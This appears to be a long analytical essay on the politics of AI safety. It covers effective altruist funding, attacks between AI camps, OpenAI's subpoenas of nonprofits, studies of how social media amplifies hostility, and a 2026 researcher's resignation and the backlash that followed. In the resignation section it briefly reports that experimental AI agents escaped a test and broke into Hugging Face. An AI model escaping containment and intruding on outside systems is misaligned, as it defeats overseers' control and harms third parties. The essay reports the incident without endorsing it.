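Critics also disagreed about what the funding was meant to achieve. In 2023 they feared that fellows preoccupied with distant risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. Two years later the Examiner connected the fellows to export controls, which restrain Nvidia, one of the largest technology companies. Both suspicions could be correct, since export controls cost Nvidia far more than they cost OpenAI. But knowing who pays a fellow isn't enough to predict which policy the fellow will support.

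The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. One of its staff, Ben Buchanan, went to work for the Biden administration while Georgetown kept paying his salary. Taxpayers ultimately paid him, even though the arrangement looks like a funder buying a government official, because the same documents show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month.

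### Andreessen's enemies

Days after the Politico report, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that his enemies were "not bad people" but "bad ideas". As 404 Media reported, he then described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

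Andreessen kept the promise not to attack people, since the list names none, but he applied guilt by association to ideas. People who worry about extinction and people who work in tech ethics have argued with each other for years, and risk management is a routine department in most banks. Andreessen presented them all as parts of one campaign and wrote that many of its ideas derived from communism. A reader who dislikes any item on the list therefore has a reason to distrust the others. He also wrote that deaths are a form of murder if they could have been prevented by an AI that was kept from existing. By that reasoning, anyone who favors delay is morally responsible for killing.

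Andreessen's opponents did the same to him. His manifesto ended with a list of recommended authors, including Beff Jezos and the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919. Critics focused on Marinetti, which was partly fair because Andreessen had adapted a line from Marinetti's earlier Futurist Manifesto. But the list also included William Nordhaus, an economist best known for advocating a carbon tax, and critics did not take this as evidence that Andreessen was an environmentalist.

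Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) compared Andreessen's philosophy to the Bankman-Fried trial, which it presented as an example of what happens when people ignore risk management in pursuit of growth. The column acknowledged that Andreessen's firm had never invested in FTX. Within a year, writers had used the same fraud to discredit both a movement that worries about technological risk and Andreessen, who thinks people worry about it too much, though neither philosophy endorses taking customers' deposits.

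### Altman's removal

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman for a lack of candor. Many people in Silicon Valley soon called the firing an effective altruist coup. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI for the world.

OpenAI had real connections to effective altruism. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged the company $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board as part of the arrangement. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of a leading effective altruist charity. Toner reportedly told OpenAI executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and the directors approached Dario Amodei about taking over and merging the company with Anthropic.

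The other two directors had no comparable ties, and one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written the long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner later gave examples of conduct that a director could object to without having an opinion about extinction. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

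After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. In March 2024, after reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. They also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, and the new directors had reason to want the matter closed. Still, the finding about motive is some evidence against the coup theory, because a company defending Altman would have gained from showing that ideologues had fired him.

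The effective altruist explanation persisted anyway, and it drew attention away from whether a chief executive had misled his board. It also gave later opponents of regulation an example to cite, and in 2024 they used the movement's name against the sponsors of California's SB 1047.

### Beff Jezos becomes Guillaume Verdon

Two weeks after Altman's dismissal, Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* identified the founder of e/acc as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Reporters had matched details from the account with public facts about Verdon, and an expert had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon. Verdon confirmed his identity in an interview. Forbes said it named him because his influence was growing.

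Pirate Wires (2023), the outlet founded by Mike Solana, called this doxing, which means publishing someone's identity against their wishes. It also accused the Forbes reporter of implying that Verdon's posts were close to white supremacy. If the reporter did imply this, it was guilt by association, because sharing a tone or an audience with extremists doesn't make someone an extremist.

The more useful discovery was that Verdon had founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup, in 2022. This gave him a financial interest in the faster AI development he was urging, and readers could not have known about it while he was anonymous. The interest matters when he predicts how well things will turn out, though readers can judge his physical argument about life and energy without knowing about it. Forbes could hardly have reported the interest without identifying him, since few people fit the description.

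The unmasking also gave the movement an official face, and critics could now hold one person answerable for every anonymous account with "e/acc" in its profile. By the end of December, Verdon had appeared on the Lex Fridman podcast under his own name.

### Sacks and Clark

By 2025 David Sacks, an investor who shared many of Andreessen's views and had long attacked effective altruism, was President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic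 Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups.

One way to test a charge of regulatory capture is to ask whom the rule burdens. The obvious rule to test was California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every startup. A subtler form of capture remains possible, since a company gains when the law requires what it already does. But OpenAI and Google also published safety frameworks already, so Anthropic's advantage over them would have been small.

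The charge that Anthropic was responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation is weaker still. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes and government use of AI that have little to do with Anthropic's warnings. Links such as Anthropic's early effective altruist investors and the several former Biden officials on its staff made the story plausible. They are a reason to read its policy proposals carefully, but they don't show that Clark was pretending to be afraid, and Sacks did not answer Clark's reasons for fear.

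Both sides then argued by pointing to Anthropic's political associations. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei rebutted the claims and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic. Sacks replied, in effect, that praise from someone who had funded lawsuits against Trump was all anyone needed to know about Anthropic.

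### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used the courts to look for a link between Musk and Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims in Musk's lawsuit, accusing him of trying to damage the company (OpenAI, 2025). Encode had submitted a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and had also worked on SB 53, California's AI safety bill. That August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about the bill.

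Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that the company wanted to know whether commercial rivals were behind it. According to The Decoder, he also told critics that delivery by sheriff was standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only suggested aligning it with other standards. Asking who funds an advocacy group is legitimate, since legislators would have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against a competitor.

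However, OpenAI asked for much more than the names of donors. Tyler Johnston, founder and sole employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that if asked about Musk's money, he would gladly have answered "man I wish". He said the actual request was practically for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, and that an insurer had refused to cover the Midas Project. One of the seven, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. OpenAI offered little evidence that Encode or the Midas Project had any such tie to him. Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and it handed over nothing.

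Calvin inferred that the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. The breadth of the requests supports that inference, but no public document establishes the motive. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas didn't "seem great", though he thought Musk was "certainly out to get us".

Calvin didn't speak publicly about the subpoena until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI when its merits mattered more. He also objected to OpenAI's request that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed a federal safety agreement or joined the EU's AI code of practice, which could have exempted the largest developers. Most people who heard about the episode in October heard about the deputy serving the subpoena at dinner before they heard about this objection.

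### Safety advocates and left-wing critics

Safety advocates explained the subpoenas by association too. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributed them to the character of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whom he credited with inventing the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" while defending Bill Clinton in the 1990s. A history of accusing critics of conspiracy makes it somewhat more likely that Lehane would do so again, but Mowshowitz was still guessing about who at OpenAI made the decision. The overbroad requests are better evidence because anyone can read them.

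Advocates have a stronger case when they cite political spending. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. The network would support AI-friendly candidates of both parties and follow Sacks's position on regulation. Voters can reasonably weigh this link between particular donors and a particular policy when a candidate receives the network's help, but it would be a mistake to extend the link to every engineer who calls himself an accelerationist. Mowshowitz came close to that mistake in 2023, when he argued that using the label meant identifying with its most extreme version.

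Left-wing writers have attacked both camps, often as two versions of the same elite. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) mocked the Trump administration's accelerationism and its campaign against effective altruists, then criticized effective altruism as a "techbro creed" with Bankman-Fried as its face. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. That may describe some donors, but Andreessen and Sacks are rich and hate the movement, so wealth can't explain who joined it.

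The left's complaint about power is stronger than its complaint about beliefs. Moskovitz's fortune paid for fellows in Senate offices, Andreessen's firm is spending money on elections, and a citizen without such money has less say over AI than either man. The complaint about power applies to donors, not to everyone who shares their opinions. Yet The New Republic illustrated its article about Silicon Valley's rich with a photograph of Eliezer Yudkowsky protesting outside OpenAI's headquarters.

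## How social media rewards attacks on opponents

Much of the quarrel over AI has taken place on X, formerly Twitter, where Jezos announced e/acc and Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Many people suspect that platforms like X reward such attacks. In their account, the platform predicts which users will respond to a post and places it high in their feeds. Because readers respond more to hostile posts than to mild ones, attacks reach more people and get more likes, which encourages the people who wrote them to write more.

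The ranking step is the best-documented part of the loop. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's software in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. A furious reply counted as engagement. The rest of the loop depends on how people behave, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

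### Naming the other side

The best-known evidence that posts about opponents spread further comes from Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They collected 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. In each post they counted words that named the other political side (such as a politician's name or a label like "leftist"), words that named the author's own side, and words that expressed emotion. They estimated how shares varied with each count, adjusting for follower count and whether the post had a link, photo or video.

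Their model uses the logarithm of the number of shares, so each extra word multiplies the shares by a constant, which was 1.67 for words naming the other side. A post expected to get 100 shares without mentioning opponents would be expected to get 167 with one such word, 279 with two, and 466 with three. The table compares the effect of three such words with that of three words of each other type.

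| Type of word | Change in shares per word | 100 shares become, after three words |
|---|---|---|
| Names the other side | +67% | 466 |
| Negative emotion | +14% | 148 |
| Moral emotion, such as outrage | +10% | 133 |
| Names the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) | 116 |
| Positive emotion | −5% | 86 |

The example assumes, as the model does, that each added word increases shares by the same percentage. The effect was 41 percent per word for news outlets and 99 percent for members of Congress, so three words would nearly triple a news outlet's shares and multiply a politician's almost eightfold.

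Each label for the other side was associated with 91 percent more shares, each name from a list of the most famous politicians with 82 percent more, and each name from the full list of members of Congress with 43 percent more. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is uncertain. If it is right, an attacker who wants an audience has a reason to pick a well-known opponent, even if someone else made the better argument.

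The study measured mentions, though, and a mention isn't always an attack. One of the most shared liberal posts announced that Trump had been impeached. Words naming the other side were associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, which suggests that many of these posts angered readers. But the data are correlational, and outlets may name opponents most often when there is big news, which people would share anyway.

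Journalists face a similar incentive. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues followed 95,282 articles from the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024). Facebook and Twitter users posted links to negative articles 91 percent more often than links to other articles, and negativity increased sharing most when the article was about the newspaper's political opponents. Watson and colleagues suggest that reporters may notice this and write more negative stories, but they did not test this.

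### Learning to be outraged

Social media users seem to learn from the response to their posts. William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues used software to track moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, and ran experiments on simulated versions of Twitter. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. People in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to the feedback. Those with moderate networks were especially sensitive to it, according to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. Crockett pointed out that outrage plays a crucial part in social change, so a platform that changes how far outrage spreads can affect which movements succeed.

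Readers overestimate how angry people are when they post about politics. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which researchers contacted people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about American politics and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt when posting. Another 650 people read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt. They overestimated the outrage but judged the happiness more accurately. People who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated the outrage more.

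In later experiments, Brady and colleagues showed some participants a feed full of outraged tweets and others a more neutral one. Those who saw the outraged feed thought Twitter users in general were more outraged and extreme, a view they based on just a few of the angriest tweets, according to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023). They also rated new outraged posts as more appropriate for the platform. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that the researchers had accidentally duplicated observations in three of the five studies, but the effects held after correction.

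Congressional aides and reporters who follow AI mainly through X may make the same mistake. A few vicious exchanges could convince them that the two camps hate each other and that no compromise would satisfy either.

### What people click on and what they want

Platforms can reply that they are only giving people what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets without knowing which set each came from.

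Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's algorithm showed users tweets that were more hostile toward political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left them feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Anger was the emotion it amplified most in political tweets. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform longer, so people evidently spend time on political posts they would rather not see.

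Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. Asking people what they want may not be enough to remove attacks on opponents, since many readers seem happy to see them.

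### Whether the feed causes the dislike

Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike of the opposing group, as distinct from disagreement over issues. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that *Science* published in 2025, provides the strongest evidence that social media feeds influence affective polarization. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, a language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan or antidemocratic hostility, such as distrust of the other side or support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that showed at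 least four.

In one experiment the extension pushed the flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra flagged posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. A day after the week ended, participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw less hostility rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of growing polarization in the United States. But the margins of error are wide enough that either effect could be close to zero, and nobody knows whether the change lasted beyond that day.

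The same experiment casts doubt on another part of the loop. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Reordering the feed also had no detectable effect on how much people used X or how often they shared posts. These results and the finding by Rathje and colleagues could both be right if people share posts about their opponents whether or not the posts are hostile, since a moderate post can name the other party too. In that case, Karpf's argument about Anthropic's interests would have been as likely to spread as the Free Beacon's insult.

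During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics run larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, they replaced the algorithm's feed with a chronological one for some users, who then used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content. In another, they showed people less content from like-minded sources. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

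In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. The views of people who switched the other way didn't change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off would therefore miss the effect it had already had on users.

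This explanation accounts for changes in opinion better than dislike of opponents, because neither switch changed affective polarization. A feed may change what people think about Ukraine or AI regulation without making them dislike anyone more.

It may also matter that Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those effects could cancel out. The Meta researchers measured attitudes up to three months after the start, and a small effect could have faded by then. None of these experiments could change what other people wrote. As Milli and colleagues point out, an algorithm can do harm by rewarding certain kinds of posts, which leads people to write more of them, and that harm reaches people on chronological feeds as well. If most of the harm happens this way, experiments that reorder a few thousand feeds would detect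 little of it.

Some hostility has little to do with feeds. A cross-national survey, *Social media users experience more political hostility*, found that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found that outside events drove all the major shifts in hostility on American political Twitter during 2020, and that users in the most hostile and like-minded networks then magnified those shifts. The quarrels about AI have followed this pattern at least loosely, flaring up around Altman's dismissal and the OpenAI subpoenas.

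### When solidarity does better

Hostile posts don't always get the most engagement. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) covers 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 American politicians, commentators and news outlets in July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump (July 13) and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race (July 21). The researchers used a language model to label posts that expressed solidarity with the author's own side or hostility to the other. The table shows how much more engagement each kind of post received than posts without that quality.

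| Period | Conservative: solidarity | Conservative: hostility | Liberal: solidarity | Liberal: hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–12 | 36% | 43% | 20% | 47% |
| After the shooting, July 13–20 | 53% | 20% | 3% (not significant) | 55% |
| After Biden's withdrawal, July 21–29 | 26% | 51% | 91% | 79% |

Hostile posts drew more engagement than posts expressing solidarity for both parties until one party suffered a shock. Solidarity then took the lead, but only among that party's accounts. Among Republican accounts, that lead disappeared within about a week. Among Democratic accounts, it was narrow and may partly have reflected enthusiasm for a new candidate rather than a response to a threat. Marks and colleagues tracked only posts by prominent partisan accounts, and the people who engage with those posts may differ from the general public.

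If AI camps behave similarly, an attack on one could help unite it. After OpenAI's board fired Altman, employees posted hearts and the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on Twitter. That looks like the same effect, but it is only one anecdote.

### A few thousand specialists on X

All the experiments above involved ordinary social media users, and most of the posts were by or about American politicians and parties. The dispute over AI risk involves perhaps a few thousand regular participants, several camps instead of two, and a lot of technical argument.

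There is some reason to expect similar behavior in debates over AI risk. The usual explanation for attacks on opponents is that people protect the standing of groups they identify with, and those groups need not be political parties. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* found that, in the debate over violent video games, threats to people's group identity motivated them to post comments discrediting the research. People who call themselves accelerationists in their profiles have at least as clear an identity to protect as gamers do.

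In *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (2024), Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues repeated the test by Rathje and colleagues on Ukrainian and pro-Russian news sources in Ukraine before Russia's 2022 invasion. Naming the other side was again usually the strongest predictor of engagement, but each such word added only 4 to 23 percent, compared with 67 percent in the American study. After the invasion, expressions of solidarity drew more engagement than hostility did. Because the results varied so much between two bitter political conflicts, the American figure is a poor estimate for arguments about AI.

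The audience differs too. A senator's followers mostly belong to one party. An AI researcher's followers may include colleagues from another camp, future employers and people who can check the claims, so a cheap shot can hurt the researcher's reputation. Brady and Crockett's finding about extreme networks suggests that in a tight circle where everyone already jokes about "decels" or "accelerationist maniacs", members may learn very little from likes, because they pick up the tone by copying each other. Likes could most change the habits of people at the edge of the dispute, such as engineers with friends on both sides.

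A small community might also be more vulnerable. If a few dozen accounts write most of what the others read, a few of them learning that attacks are rewarded can change the tone for everyone. Some participants, such as Andreessen and Musk, have larger audiences than most senators. Musk also controls X, so researchers can't assume its ranking treats the camps alike.

None of these studies measured how much engagement attacks get in the AI dispute, whether X ranks them higher, or whether seeing them makes researchers think less of the other camp. A count of posts attacking AI safety, such as the one for September 2026, doesn't show whether the feed rewarded them. Attacks are also harder to count in this dispute, because a word list that treats "doom" as an insult would misread safety researchers who use it about their own forecasts, and a post naming Yudkowsky might be praising him.

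An experiment like the one by Piccardi and colleagues would be difficult to run in a community of 4,000 people. They planned for at least 1,100 participants to detect shifts of 2 to 2.5 degrees, so researchers would have to persuade more than a quarter of the community to install software that rearranges their feeds. The method Brady and colleagues used would be much easier to apply. Researchers could ask people who had just attacked the other camp how angry they were, and then ask congressional aides to guess how angry those people had been.

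## The Coxon resignation and the campaign against effective altruism, autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts. The thread had 173 million views by September 25, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). It named no individuals and didn't mention effective altruism. Within a week, the White House and the Pentagon were answering warnings like Coxon's by attacking effective altruists.

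### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a thread, Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. The thread contained several kinds of claim, which outsiders would have to judge in different ways.

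| Claim | Kind | How an outsider could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon did pretraining research at both companies for three years | Fact | Employment records |
| The Hugging Face attack was a warning shot | Fact and interpretation | OpenAI disclosed in July that its experimental agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| Senior people sound measured in the press but express fear in private | Testimony | Only by asking them |
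| Many at OpenAI haven't absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff have but feel locked in a race | Testimony | Only by asking them |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Forecast | By the arguments for it, and later by events |
| Private companies shouldn't take this gamble, and a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary | Policy judgment | Readers can weigh it themselves |

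Coxon offered no documents and reported no specific violation. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He feared that the pressure to race would force the company to cut corners later. So when he wrote that Anthropic wasn't acting responsibly, he was criticizing its decision to race, and readers who took his thread as an insider's report of misconduct were mistaken.

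### What his colleagues said

The testimony most needed confirmation, and people at both companies quickly provided some. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

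The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) collected other replies in *I Agree With Jacob*. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", which is sympathetic but doesn't confirm any specific claim. Five days after the thread appeared, Dario Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him."

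Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. In an essay published the day before, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting model training or technical progress. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and that private companies should not be making this decision. As paddo read it, Amodei's plan let Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Amodei proposed legislation in November.

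These replies are good evidence of what their writers believe, but weaker evidence for Coxon's broader statement about "the people building AI", because colleagues who thought he was exaggerating had less reason to say so in public. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, while Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which was little more than three years away. A 10 percent estimate from someone who works on the problem is still a personal judgment. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent, for a broader set of outcomes.

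paddo thought the agreement of colleagues explained the thread's reach. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar warning, drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Hubinger did reply within hours, which fits. But the thread also appeared seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, while AI companies were preparing to sell shares, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it immediately, so nobody can say how much the replies added.

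Some critics did answer Coxon on the merits. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, started from a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. He objected that people warning about extinction leave the hazard vague, since "AI" can mean almost anything, and he asked what outcome could be "similarly bad", a phrase he took from Marks. A supporter could reply that they mean a fairly specific hazard, a system that can improve itself and that nobody can control. But Coxon's seven posts didn't explain how such a system would kill everyone, so the complaint was fair.

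Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about it. The thread did contain a thin answer: agreements between American companies to slow down, possibly a temporary ban, and an appeal to researchers to demand different conditions.

### Attention turns to Coxon

Some of the early questions about Coxon were reasonable, because warnings of extinction can double as advertising for AI companies. Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to exaggerate if the thread worked as advertising for the whole industry, but a reason to stay quiet if it made investors or regulators more nervous. Giving up the Anthropic equity is decent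 evidence that he was sincere, while the OpenAI shares aren't evidence either way.

People also argued over how long he had worked at Anthropic. Coxon said four months, which matches his account of the equity, since employees vest after six. Critics said six weeks. paddo cited a report that he had joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. The dispute matters for his description of Anthropic's culture, since a newcomer could easily misjudge people, but much less for his description of OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

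Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and commentator, replied to Coxon with surprise at "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job." A screenshot in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows about 20,000 views for that reply and 169 million for the original post. The journalist Kat Tenbarge also stressed the short tenure in her September 12 newsletter, *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026), subtitled "Behind the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". She was criticizing the industry from the left, so this line of attack wasn't limited to one party.

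The fullest case came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued on September 15 that the press had the story backward. In his account, Coxon was not a programmer whose work had alarmed him. He was a longtime believer in AI doom who had gone to work at the labs and then picked his moment to speak, with help from an organized network. Goertzel gave three main reasons:

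- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship program of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel attributed the amount to the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, and described it as "online gossip".
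- 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career service, had for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

If the history is right, it changes how people should read the resignation. A skeptic who joins an AI company and leaves frightened is some evidence that what happens inside is frightening, whereas someone who was already frightened might have quit whatever he saw there. But Coxon had not written that the work converted him, and his claims about what his colleagues believe don't depend on what he believed in 2021. The career advice is weaker evidence still, because 80,000 Hours gave it to everyone. Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fears were sincere and his technical record real.

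There is better evidence that somebody planned the publicity. According to paddo, skeptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. That looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which a source gives a reporter a story early and the reporter agrees to hold it until a set time. Émile Torres, the left-wing critic who helped coin "TESCREAL", also saw what appeared to be a "coordinated effort". Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, and Goertzel disagree about a great deal, but both treated good public relations as something they had uncovered. Planning would have been damaging if Coxon had presented the thread as spontaneous, or if the planners had told Hubinger what to write, but neither critic gave evidence of this.

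### From a researcher to a movement

On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The same week, a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes this turn and quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian."

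Neither Trump's comparison nor Michael's remark addresses whether an AI system could escape control. Calling the fear a hoax implies that the people spreading it know it is false, but Hubinger, Amodei and Coxon had all just said they believed it, at some harm to their employers' reputations or their own finances. Michael's remark is about where the concern comes from, and the concern could be right even if every safety researcher had learned it from an effective altruist.

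David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised Trump, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", Hallas (2026) reported on September 16 in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Sacks also blamed groups linked to effective altruism, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Ten months earlier, Roytburg (2025) had reported in Fortune that Sacks used the same phrase for what he said was a $1 billion plot to turn people against AI. Sacks therefore had an explanation ready before Coxon resigned, and would probably have applied it to any prominent warning.

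The government then repeated the message as a campaign. On September 17, Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The article was illustrated with an image that the Defense Department account had posted. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His complaint seems to concern the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, which began months before Coxon resigned.

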